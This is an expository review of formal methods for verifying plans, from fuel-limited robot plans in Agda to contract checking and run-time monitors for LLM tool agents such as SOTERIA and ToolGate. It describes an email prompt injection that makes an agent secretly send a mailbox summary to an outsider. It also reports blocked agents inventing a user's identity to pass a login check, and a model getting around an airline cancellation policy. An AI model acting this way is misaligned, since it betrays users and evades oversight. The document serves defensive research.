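The planner has everyone's location but not the fuel level. For simplicity, the taxis share one tank, and each action uses one unit of fuel.

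Hill and colleagues enforce the fuel limit with dependent types, which can contain values such as numbers. The handler's type specifies that it takes a state with n + 1 units of fuel and returns a state with n units. Agda rejects any execution program that could call this handler with no fuel, so the program must check the fuel before each action and return an error if none is left.

The taxi plan finishes with three units of fuel, but with two it stops before the third step, and person 1 is still at location 1. Agda accepts the execution program in both cases, because the type guarantees only that no action starts without fuel. The user has to run the plan, or simulate it first, to find out whether it has enough. A successful simulation is reliable only as long as the real run matches it.

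The second property is that trips are shared fairly between male and female drivers. Before each passenger trip, the program calculates the share of trips each group would have afterwards. It goes ahead only if it can construct a proof that the shares are acceptable. Otherwise, it returns an error containing a proof that they are not. The rule applies only once the total reaches ten trips per driver, so it doesn't affect the plan above, which has two passenger trips.

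A correct proof of this property does not make the rule sensible. Suppose one of the three drivers is a woman, and the rule requires women to have at least 30% of the trips. If she has driven 5 of the first 29, driving the thirtieth would raise her share to only 20%. The program would refuse that trip, even though the trip would bring the shares closer together, and it would refuse all other passenger trips too.

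Hill and colleagues wrote the taxi example in Agda by hand because they had not yet updated the 2020 script to match their changes to the formalisation. The user also has to write each new handler, and the paper leaves open what a robot should do after an error. The new version also simplifies the logic so that proofs start from one complete state, as a replay does, and no longer cover all the states that satisfy a precondition.

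Both papers deal only with sequences of actions, without tests, loops or sensing. Their methods therefore cannot handle even plan A, which charges the battery only if it is below 20. Numbers appear in the handler but not in the actions' preconditions and effects, so the planner cannot reason about them.

### Proof that no plan exists

A planner may also report that a problem has no solution, which leaves no plan to replay. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) describes inductive certificates, a kind of evidence that the planner can supply instead. An inductive certificate is a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. It is in effect a loop invariant for the plan "repeat any action you like". In the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, for example, if one car blocks the exit in every position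 the player can reach, those positions form such a set.

Certificates like these can be far longer than plans. Their length can be exponential in the size of the problem, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. For problems in which actions take time, they translate the question of whether a plan exists into one about timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast, unverified program searches for the answer and produces a certificate, which a verified checker examines. Because the checker is verified and they proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, an error in the search program cannot lead the system to accept a false claim of unsolvability.

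Nicodemus found a serious error in Helve, a certificate checker that had not been proved correct. One of its rules should test whether one set of actions is contained in another, but a wrong variable name made it compare the second set with itself. The test therefore always succeeded, and someone could have exploited it to certify that some solvable problems have no solution. His own checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, was unfinished when he defended his thesis in January 2026. He had proved its general rules sound, but it could not yet process actual certificates because it lacked the data structures for representing sets of states.

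## Contracts for plans written by language models

The validators in the previous section need a finished plan and a formal description of its actions. A language model that uses tools, such as an email program or a payment service, often provides neither. It chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, so before the first call a checker has only that call to examine. If the model instead writes out all its steps before taking any, the plan is a program, and the methods of Hoare, Dijkstra and King apply to it.

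### Generate, verify, then execute

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that decides what to do step by step. The agent has tools to fetch and send email, and its user asks for a summary of her inbox. One of the emails contains instructions to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and not mention it. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so it follows them, and the attacker receives a summary before the user sees hers.

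Meijer's remedy is to make the model write the whole workflow as structured data before any tool runs. Each step names a tool, its arguments, a label for the result and the next step. The inbox request becomes:

1. Fetch the emails and label the result "emails fetched".
2. Summarise "emails fetched" and label the result "email summary".
3. Return "email summary".

The labels stand for values that nobody knows yet, as β and ν did for the battery level and the number of boxes. The malicious email arrives as part of the value of "emails fetched", after the list of steps is complete, so it can't add a step. It can still mislead the language model that writes the summary.

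Bad instructions can also reach the model earlier, through a tool's description or the user's own request. If the fetching tool's description contains an instruction to send every summary to an outside address, the model may include that step in its workflow. Meijer therefore adds a verification stage between writing the workflow and running it, an approach he calls "generate, verify, then execute". His example policy forbids any flow of data from the fetching tool into the body of an email to an address outside the company. Static analysis tools can search the workflow for such a flow.

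The same policy can serve as a precondition of the sending tool, requiring that either the address is inside the company or the message contains nothing derived from the mailbox. In the altered workflow, the address is a fixed outside address and the message is "email summary", which comes from the mailbox. Both conditions are false whatever the inbox contains, so the workflow fails the check without any email being fetched.

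Meijer gives tools postconditions as well, including a frame condition for a tool that deletes files. He suggests passing the contracts to an SMT solver such as Z3, or to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The checker would then use each tool's contract instead of analyzing its code, as it did with the supplier's charger.

He proposes this use of solvers but reports no experiments. He notes that nobody has formally measured how making a plan first affects the quality of an agent's answers, although he expects it to help. Some conditions would still need to be checked while the plan runs, just as Java checks array indexes while a program runs.

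### Four designs from 2026

*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (Marron, 2026) has agents write their plans in Bosque, a programming language designed for automatic analysis. The SUNDEW checker looks for contract violations in the plan, and the MINT system runs the plan. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models workflows in Lean, the proof assistant that Nicodemus used for his certificate checker. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a triple for each tool as the model calls it, with no plan written in advance. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's plan for a household robot with hand-written rules about each action.

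| | Bosque and SUNDEW | Lean4Agent | ToolGate | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the plan | Program without loops | Graph of steps with English instructions | One call at a time | List of actions, grouped by sub-goal |
| Source of the contracts | Whoever writes the programming interface | A language model, from the instructions | Not clearly stated | The researchers, in about 250 lines of code |
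| Established beforehand | No contract can fail, for data of limited size | Earlier steps supply what each step needs | Nothing | Each action's precondition holds in the predicted state |
| Checked during the run | All contracts, and access to resources | Whether each step met its postcondition | Preconditions before calls, postconditions on results | Each action's precondition |
| Tested on | No agent tasks | Software repair; questions about papers | Web services and other tools | Simulated household tasks |

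### Finding a violation before the run

In Marron's main example, a user wants to pay a friend half of a lunch bill. The plan passes the friend's message to a language model, asks it for half of the bill, stops if no amount comes back, and otherwise transfers the amount. The interface for transfers has two preconditions:

- The amount is above zero.
- The amount is within the user's payment limit, or the event log contains the user's approval of this payment.

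The event log records what has happened during the run, and neither developers nor agents can alter it. SUNDEW treats it as part of the state.

The checker can't predict the language model's answer, so it treats the amount as an unknown, α. When the plan reaches the transfer, nothing guarantees that α is within the limit, and no earlier step has requested approval, so any α above the limit is a counterexample. SUNDEW can then report to the agent that the amount may exceed the limit and that approval is missing. Marron prefers this to a single failing test, because the agent might fix the plan only for that case. α could also be zero or negative, unless the type for dollar amounts excludes those values, but Marron's sample message doesn't mention this.

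He also suggests giving the agent the weakest precondition at various points in its plan. Just before the transfer, the weakest precondition is "α is above zero, and α is within the limit or the user has approved the payment". Suppose the agent inserts "if α is above the limit, ask for approval". Working back through that test gives the condition "α is above zero, and if α is above the limit, the request ends in approval". No contract for the request can guarantee this, because the user may refuse. The agent therefore has to add a second test, which stops the plan after a refusal.

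The agent can use SUNDEW to check each call before adding it to the plan, so it doesn't keep writing a plan that has already failed.

SUNDEW needs no help from its user because Bosque omits the features that would require it. The language has no loops and processes lists with built-in operations, such as applying a function to every element, so nobody has to find a loop invariant. Most of the language translates into formulas that a solver can always decide. The exceptions are strings and sequences, including the event log, so SUNDEW limits their size. A plan that passes could therefore still fail on a longer list or log.

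A step in Lean4Agent is an English instruction to a language model, such as "verify the fix", and no code determines its effect. Another language model reads the instruction and writes the step's precondition and postcondition. Some predicates in these conditions have exact definitions, such as the predicate that a variable contains data in a certain format. Others are only English descriptions, and for these Lean checks little more than that the variable exists.

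Lean then proves that the earlier steps establish each step's precondition. In one workflow for repairing software, no step had access to the earlier conversation, so the verification step lacked evidence it needed from the repair step. Lean4Agent found this fault without running the workflow.

These proofs assume that whenever a step's precondition holds, the language model "can produce" a result that satisfies the postcondition. Read literally, this assumption is a diamond formula, so a chain of such steps shows that the workflow can succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will.

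SAGE's check is closer to the plan validators. The checker tracks where the robot has arrived and what it has found, is holding, and has opened or switched on. It replays the plan and stops at the first action whose precondition is false, such as picking up a potato from a closed fridge. It returns the reason to the language model, which rewrites that sub-goal. VAL also tests whether the goal holds at the end, but SAGE's goal is an English sentence with no formula to test, so an empty plan would pass its check.

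### Checking each call as it happens

ToolGate suits a model that decides step by step. It keeps a list of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type, and handles a request for a tool as follows:

1. It finds the tools whose descriptions best match the request and ranks them.
2. It skips any tool whose precondition is false in the trusted state.
3. It runs the best remaining tool and tests the postcondition on the result.
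4. If the result passes, it goes into the trusted state. Otherwise ToolGate discards it and tries the next tool.

In one example, the question is about the weather in New York. The first tool returns a temperature and the word "sunny", but its postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result. A second tool returns all three values and passes.

In a proof, a triple lets the checker assume the postcondition after the call. ToolGate checks the postcondition instead, so it can catch a tool that violates its contract, but only after the tool has acted. Discarding a weather report does no harm, but discarding a payment receipt doesn't return the money, so a tool with lasting effects needs a precondition strong enough to prevent a bad call.

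The other three designs also act during the run. MINT stops a task when a contract fails, and can be set up to undo the task's changes. To find the step that went wrong, Lean4Agent checks each step's output against its postcondition, using Lean, Python code or a language model as judge. If a robot's action fails, SAGE rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal and checks the new steps before the robot takes them.

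### What the experiments measured

Marron reports only one timing. SUNDEW took 7 milliseconds to prove that a function for finding the sign of a whole number always returns a value from −1 to 1. No one has yet tested whether SUNDEW's messages help agents write better plans.

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four language models on the benchmarks ToolBench, which contains more than 16,000 web services, and MCP-Universe, which connects models to live tools. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate's average success rate across three MCP-Universe domains was 57.0%, compared with 51.5% for the best of five other methods. The lead comes from only a few tasks. In repository management, for example, ToolGate led by 15 successes to 13, out of 33 tasks. ToolGate trailed in some comparisons. For example, on one group of ToolBench tasks with DeepSeek V3.2, language-model judges preferred its solutions to a reference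 solution 81.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a rival method.

Removing parts of ToolGate gives better evidence about the contracts themselves. Without the precondition check, GPT-5.2's average on MCP-Universe fell from 57.0% to 52.5%. Without the postcondition check it fell to 46.2%, and without either it fell to 37.6%, slightly below the score of a plain depth-first search. The two checks together rejected 29.4% of tool requests on this benchmark. The most common reason was that the model had made up a value, such as a file identifier. The second most common was that the tool had reported success but returned an empty result.

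To test Lean4Agent, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their contracts. On each of two benchmarks, they used five other models to compare three workflows that passed verification with three that failed. One benchmark had 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real faults in public code, and the other had 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers.

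| | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems solved | 58.27% | 43.47% |
| Paper questions answered correctly | 36.60% | 27.53% |

The experiment is smaller than the number of problems suggests, because all five models ran the same six workflows on each benchmark. The workflows that passed verification also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, so verification may have picked out workflows that were better written in general. It would still be a useful filter in that case, but we couldn't use the difference between the two groups to estimate how much the faults Lean found hurt the performance of the workflows that failed.

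The contracts written by the language model were mostly correct. A manual review of 1,460 predicates found 36 errors, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts. Many faults appeared only when the checker analyzed the workflow as a whole. Of the 40 workflows for paper questions, 21 failed verification, but only 8 failed after Wang and colleagues removed the predicates about how information and context pass between steps.

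A companion method, LeanEvolve, revises a workflow after a failed run. According to the paper's tables, this raised the average on the software problems from 58.27% to 65.73%. Some of the gain may come from another attempt, since the revised workflow ran on the same problem after the model had seen test feedback. A comparison on 20 paper questions that initially went wrong avoids this difficulty. Revisions guided by the failed predicates solved about 22% of them, and revisions without that guidance solved about 15%.

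Bui and colleagues tested SAGE with five open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on 75 tasks in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. On the standard tasks, SAGE tied with the best other planners. The main measure was completeness, the share of a task's relevant objects that the plan touches, and 52% of cases were so easy that every strong method got a perfect score. On 74 longer tasks, made by joining two or three goals, SAGE's completeness was 0.06 to 0.23 higher than the best other planner's, depending on the model.

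SAGE also breaks tasks into sub-goals and retrieves earlier plans, so this lead doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Two other tests come closer:

- As a filter in front of several planners, the rules blocked 206 actions before the simulated robot took them. For a planner that writes its whole plan in one go, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 0.107. For planners with more structure, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.
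- On VirtualHome, a separate benchmark, switching the rules on removed redundant steps and made the small models' plans easier to execute. It did not make the plans more likely to reach the goal.

The VirtualHome result is what we would expect from a check that covers preconditions and ignores the postcondition.

### Translating plans into temporal logic

Model checking, another way to verify a plan, searches a finite network of states for a run that violates a temporal formula. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to translate English descriptions of plans into input for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, and each action became an update that takes place only if its precondition holds. Another variable kept the actions in order. The specification was F(goal), meaning that the goal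 will be true at some point.

The plans came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers, and the system only had to decide whether each plan was valid. For comparison, the researchers had the same models classify the plans without any formal check.

| Model | Accuracy with model checking | Cases without a verdict | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.06% | 34.61% | 80.37% |
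| GPT-5 | 95.89% | 6.87% | 99.59% |

The accuracy figures for model checking leave out the cases without a verdict, which arose from syntax errors in the translation. If we count these as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89%, so asking the language model directly worked better on this task. Model checking does produce a formal model of the plan that a person can inspect, and the checker can return a counterexample. But Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

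Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated English planning problems into PDDL. Of the translations, 96.1% had valid syntax, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

F(goal) is also weaker than a postcondition. A plan that puts block a on block b and then takes it off satisfies F(a on b), although the goal is false at the end. The formula for the postcondition has to be "whenever the plan is at its last stage, the goal holds".

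Unlike postconditions, temporal formulas can describe the course of a run. The plans "log in; read the file" and "read the file; log in" both end with the agent logged in and the file read, so no postcondition about those two facts can distinguish them. The formula "the agent does not read the file until it has logged in" rules out the second plan. Similarly, "the agent never sends data outside the company" rules out a leak in the middle of a plan, even if every later step is harmless.

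Contracts can express some of these requirements if the state records enough about earlier steps. A precondition "the agent is logged in" on the reading tool requires login to come before reading, and Marron's event log lets a precondition refer to any earlier approval. Neither can express the requirement that an agent meant to run indefinitely, like the coffee robot, eventually answers every request.

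### Plans that change during the task

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026. Fifteen of the studies verify something before execution, but most of these need a finite workflow graph fixed in advance. One of them, AgentProof, examined 18 such workflows and found structural defects in 27%. It can verify graphs of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. Dantas and colleagues object that most deployed agents make up their plans as they go, in response to what they find, instead of following a fixed graph, so a check before deployment can't cover those plans.

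Checking one action at a time avoids this problem, but an agent that is blocked may try another unsafe action. The survey cites a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried other unsafe ones, such as making up a user's identity to get past a login check. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. Still, it suggests that a high rate of blocked actions is a poor predictor of whether a task will end well.

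Meijer's architecture addresses the objection about fixed graphs. A workflow has to be finite and complete when the checker receives it, but it can be new. If verification is part of generating a plan, every plan can be checked, including one the model has just written for a single request. SOTERIA also relies on this. Checking need not add much time, since SAGE's rules take 0.008 milliseconds per plan, far less than the language model takes to write one.

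The reply works best when the agent can foresee what it will have to do. If it must read a customer's complaint before choosing a remedy, it can write a plan with a branch for each kind of complaint, or it can verify a short plan for reading the complaint and write another one afterwards. Hoare's rule for sequences could join the two short plans, but the second doesn't exist when the first starts, so no proof at that point can show that an acceptable continuation will be available. The customer's text can also influence the second plan, so that plan needs to be verified against the same policies as the first.

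## SOTERIA, a system that verifies a plan before any tool is called

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new plan at each turn of its conversation with a customer. A verifier checks the plan before the agent calls any tool, and a monitor checks each call as the agent makes it.

SOTERIA uses tool contracts to specify individual calls and policy rules to specify the sequence of calls. An example of a policy rule is "before cancelling a reservation, check that none of its flights has already departed".

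A language model drafts both kinds of formula from the company's written policy and the tools' documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add missing ones. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three sets of tasks. They ended up with 24 policy formulas for an airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for work with files and other software. Every task in a set uses the same formulas.

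### A plan for cancelling a reservation

A SOTERIA plan is a graph. He and colleagues call its points "states", but we call them stages here to avoid confusion with states of the world. The arrows between stages are transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and may then update variables. A transition can also have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan may take the transition.

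In their main example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. The airline requires the check for departed flights and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. (The full policy has exceptions, for instance for business class and insured passengers.) The language model writes this plan:

1. **Look up.** Fetch the reservation with number rid and store it as resv.
2. **Check age.** Compute the hours since booking and store them as hrs.
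3. **Check rules.** If hrs ≤ 24, go to "cancel". Otherwise go to "not permitted".
4. **Cancel.** Call the cancellation tool and go to "done".

"Done" is an accepting stage, which means the task is complete. "Not permitted" is a halting stage, where the agent stops because it can't safely continue. The plan never checks whether a flight has departed, and the verifier has to find this fault.

### The growing symbolic state

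For each stage s, the verifier keeps a symbolic state Σ(s), a formula that covers every case possible at that stage. To move along a transition, it takes the conjunction of the old symbolic state, the guard, and the postcondition of the tool that the transition calls. The table shows what each step adds, with plausible postconditions for the tools.

| Stage | Added on the way there |
|---|---|
| Look up | Plan's precondition: rid is a valid reservation number |
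| Check age | Lookup tool's postcondition: resv is the record for rid |
| Check rules | Time tool's postcondition: hrs is the time since booking |
| Cancel | Guard: hrs ≤ 24 |
| Not permitted | Guard: hrs > 24 |
| Done | Cancellation tool's postcondition: the reservation's status is "cancelled" |

The symbolic state at "cancel" contains the first four rows. If several transitions lead to the same stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or" to keep every case.

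For each call to a tool a with arguments v, the verifier must prove

Σ(s) and g implies Pₐ(v),

where g is the guard and Pₐ is the tool's precondition. This is the same requirement as the strict rule for carry. At "cancel", for instance, everything known about rid and hrs must imply the precondition of the cancellation tool.

The verifier also proves that the plan can't get stuck. Every non-terminal stage must meet two conditions:

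- Σ(s) is satisfiable. If it isn't, no run can reach the stage, and the plan contains a dead branch.
- Σ(s) implies g₁ or g₂ or ... or gₙ, where these are the guards on the outgoing transitions.

The guards at "check rules" are hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, which cover every case. If the model had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, neither guard would hold for a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago, and the proof would fail.

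SOTERIA rejects any plan whose graph contains a cycle, so a run can visit each stage at most once. As long as every tool call returns, the run will end at an accepting or halting stage. Plans therefore cannot include instructions like "try again until the payment succeeds", although the plan language can apply an action to each item in a list.

### A log of calls and a failed proof

The rule about departed flights can't be part of the cancellation tool's contract, because that contract refers only to the tool's own inputs and output. So the verifier adds a history to the symbolic state. This history is much like Marron's event log but exists only in the proof. It consists of a step counter, a log of calls for each tool named in a policy rule, and a record of which tool results each variable came from. Each log entry contains the step number, the arguments and the result.

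Let C be the log of cancellations and F the log of checks for departed flights. The policy rule becomes:

For every entry c in C, there is an entry f in F such that f.step < c.step, f.rid = c.rid and f.result = true.

SOTERIA translates the plan into Dafny and places this formula at both terminal stages. At "not permitted", the plan has cancelled nothing, so C is empty and the formula is true. At "done", C has one entry but F is empty, so no suitable f exists. The formula is therefore false, and Dafny reports an error there. SOTERIA returns the failed rule to the language model, which has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

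The plan needs both a call to the missing check and a guard that sends it to "not permitted" if the check returns false. The check's contract allows either result, so the verifier must consider a run in which it returns false, and the formula would still fail if the plan added only the call. With the guard, the symbolic state at "cancel" includes the fact that the check returned true, and the proof succeeds.

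Recording where values came from lets SOTERIA check rules such as "a refund must be based on the reservation". If the plan sets the amount to the price in resv, the amount inherits a tag from the lookup tool. If the plan then sets the amount to 500, the tag disappears and the plan breaks the rule. The tag shows only that the amount depends on a lookup, so twice the price would also pass. All calls to the same tool share one tag, so a plan that has looked up two reservations could refund one at the price of the other without breaking this rule. The airline's 24 formulas don't use these tags and instead compare the inputs and outputs of calls directly.

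### Reusing verified sub-plans

Most requests combine a few standard procedures. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the language model writes a short parent plan that invokes a cancellation sub-plan and then a refund sub-plan. Each sub-plan can end in an accepting or a halting stage, and the parent plan specifies what to do in either case. The verifier checks the parent plan using only the sub-plans' contracts, not their steps. The three checks that He and colleagues list (tool contracts, progress and policy rules) don't include a proof that a sub-plan meets its own postcondition, although the parent plan relies on it.

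A plan can also use a language model to make a judgement, such as choosing suitable flights. The plan includes conditions that the answer must meet, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats. The proof assumes the answer meets these conditions, and the system checks this during the run. If the model still hasn't produced an answer that meets them after a fixed number of attempts, the plan halts.

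He and colleagues measured the effect of sub-plans on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. With a library of sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning turns gave a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything in one plan. The median plan shrank from 11 stages to 8, and the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. The remaining failures were also easier to repair because they were mainly syntax errors. Without sub-plans, most failures came from breaking a policy rule, which often meant redesigning the plan.

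If no attempt succeeds, SOTERIA uses the plan for which it could prove the most and warns the executor about the unproved rules.

### When the executor departs from the plan

The executor is also a language model. It receives the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive, but it may call any tool. The proof covers only runs that follow the plan.

Language models often don't follow the plan they are given. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents a plan and tested whether their actions matched its steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. Depending on the model and benchmark, the actions matched in only 12% to 68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps and 4.8% of those with six or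 seven.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and described the plan in its prompt as "only advisory". When they repeated the plan every five steps, all four models they tested solved more problems. SOTERIA's flowchart works as a similar reminder, but it doesn't force the executor to follow the plan.

The SpecMonitor, SOTERIA's run-time monitor, therefore stands between the executor and the tools:

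1. It tests the tool's precondition on the actual arguments and blocks the call if the test fails.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks it if any policy rule would then be false.
3. After an approved call, it tests the tool's postcondition. If this is false, it stops the run, because the proof relied on a contract that is wrong.
4. At the end of the task, it looks for required calls that the executor never made.

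Suppose the executor looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor finds no earlier check for departed flights, so it blocks the call and returns the reason. The executor then runs the check, which returns true, and its second attempt to cancel succeeds. Since all the values are known by then, the monitor evaluates the formulas directly, as a plan validator does, and needs no solver.

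Blocking tool calls can't enforce every rule. One of the file rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An agent breaks this rule by omitting a call, so the monitor has nothing to block and can only report the omission at the end of the task. The verifier can reject a plan if any path lacks the reading step. It can also rule out dead ends that a monitor would detect only after an irreversible action.

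SOTERIA also has a strict mode, in which the executor may make only the calls that the plan allows at its current stage. If the customer also asks to see reservation RES456 just before the cancellation, the strict mode blocks this harmless lookup because the plan doesn't include it, while the usual mode permits it because it breaks no rule. The strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and doesn't use the SpecMonitor. He and colleagues used the flowchart in their experiments, so the results below don't measure the strict mode.

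Robotics researchers had already combined proofs with run-time monitors. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that works with the prover KeYmaera X. The prover checks a mathematical model of a machine, so its proof guarantees the real machine's safety only if the machine behaves like the model. ModelPlex derives a monitor from the proof and proves the monitor correct. The monitor compares sensor readings with the model and can override the controller with a safe fallback. For example, a proof can be valid for a model of a bouncing ball that loses no energy, but a real ball loses energy and would violate the monitor. SOTERIA's postcondition test serves the same purpose for tools. He and colleagues don't report a correctness proof for their monitor or for the program that translates plans into Dafny.

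### Completed tasks and successful tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands. They used four language models, each with one attempt per task, and compared SOTERIA with four alternatives:

- no guardrail, with the policy in the prompt;
- NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call;
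- AgentSpec, which checks rules during the run;
- Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC), which checks preconditions and invariants during the run.

The airline and shop tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which an agent talks to a simulated customer. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes the scoring as an exact match between the final database and the correct one. An agent can therefore get full marks after breaking the policy. The benchmark marked one airline task correct even though GPT-5.4-mini had upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking whether any flights had departed.

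He and colleagues therefore report both raw utility, which is the share of tasks completed according to the benchmark, and success, which is the share completed without breaking any rule. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail had a raw utility of 48% and a success rate of 34%.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found a similar gap in *Beyond Task Completion*, where 27% to 78% of three models' successes on an earlier version of the benchmark involved a violation. They used GPT-5 as the judge and also counted false statements to the customer, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

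The table compares SOTERIA with the best of the four alternatives on each measure. SOTERIA's two figures are always equal because none of its runs broke a rule.

| Tasks | Model | Best alternative: success | Best alternative: raw utility | SOTERIA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 56.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 58.0% | 70.0% |
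| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2% | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| Shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6% | 38.6% | 56.1% |
| Shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
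| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 30.2% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA has the highest success rate in every row, and its average is 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. It also has the highest raw utility on the airline and shop tasks, apart from one tie, so its lead there doesn't depend on how He and colleagues define a violation.

The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the shop tasks. Without a guardrail, the model often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With SOTERIA, it made the change every time, because the plan specified which change to make and when. This improvement comes more from planning than from preventing violations.

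The unassisted models may have performed below their ability because He and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort. None completed more than 54% of the shop tasks, whereas Cao and colleagues recorded 79% for GPT-5 on the earlier benchmark's retail tasks. The models, settings and possibly the tasks differ between the two studies, but SOTERIA might have a smaller lead over a stronger agent.

On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks (30.2%) without a guardrail and 8 (18.6%) with SOTERIA. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 7 to 4. He and colleagues conclude that "safety and utility need not be traded off", but with these two models the owner would have had to choose between them. The choice depends on how much the rules matter. The most common violations on Toolathlon were writing a file without first looking at the workspace or without reading the file back afterwards, and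 a user might forgive these if the file was correct. The paper doesn't explain why the models completed fewer tasks. Poor plans are one possible cause, since Liu and colleagues found that their programming agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan.

Each model attempted each task only once in the main experiment. He et al. then repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing SOTERIA three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA averaged a 50.8% success rate and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both NeMo (37.6%) and the agent without a guardrail (35.2%) were clearly behind SOTERIA.

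On the airline and shop tasks, SOTERIA cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much per task as the same model without a guardrail, because it writes a new plan at every turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and on these SOTERIA cost less than running without a guardrail for all four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, a Toolathlon task cost $0.43 instead of $0.97. Planning on the airline tasks usually added between half a second and three seconds per turn.

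### What 100% conformance measures

He et al. define conformance as the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. SOTERIA scored 100% for every model on every benchmark, while the alternatives scored between 42% and 93%.

The appendix defines a conforming run as one that satisfies every tool precondition and every formula in a set Φ. The SpecMonitor checks the same formulas before each call, and the appendix lists them as the specifications used in the evaluation. Runs were therefore scored against formulas that the monitor had already enforced. If the monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, the scorer will find no such call, so most of the 100% conformance rate follows from the design. The result confirms that the monitor worked and that the agents made the required later calls, such as reading a file back, which blocking alone can't ensure.

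The score doesn't independently measure whether the agents followed the airline's written policy. People wrote the formulas, and He and colleagues report fixing wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results. An error in a formula would affect the monitor and the score in the same way. The formulas also cover only tool calls, so an agent could tell a customer something false about the refund policy and still conform to them. A fairer test would have people who hadn't seen the formulas judge the runs against the original policy.

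Conformance alone is also easy to achieve, because an agent that calls no tools breaks none of these rules. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec reached 93% conformance but completed no tasks successfully.

### What the plan and the monitor each contributed

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the success rate and the number of violations.

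| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 violations | 32%, 27 violations |
| With verification | 46%, 10 violations | 32%, 24 violations |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50%, 12 violations | 38%, 22 violations |
| With the monitor as well | 60%, 0 violations | 62%, 0 violations |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. This reduction could be due to chance, since the number of violations without a guardrail had a standard deviation of 4.2 across the five repeated runs.

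He and colleagues write that violations can remain after verification because a plan was only partly verified or because the executor departed from it. For GPT-5.4-mini, the executor seems to be the main cause. With sub-plans, about 96% of planning turns produced a fully verified plan, yet 12 violations remained. The 96% comes from a separate experiment with the monitor on, so we can't match individual violations to plans, but the few plans that weren't fully verified are unlikely to account for most of the violations.

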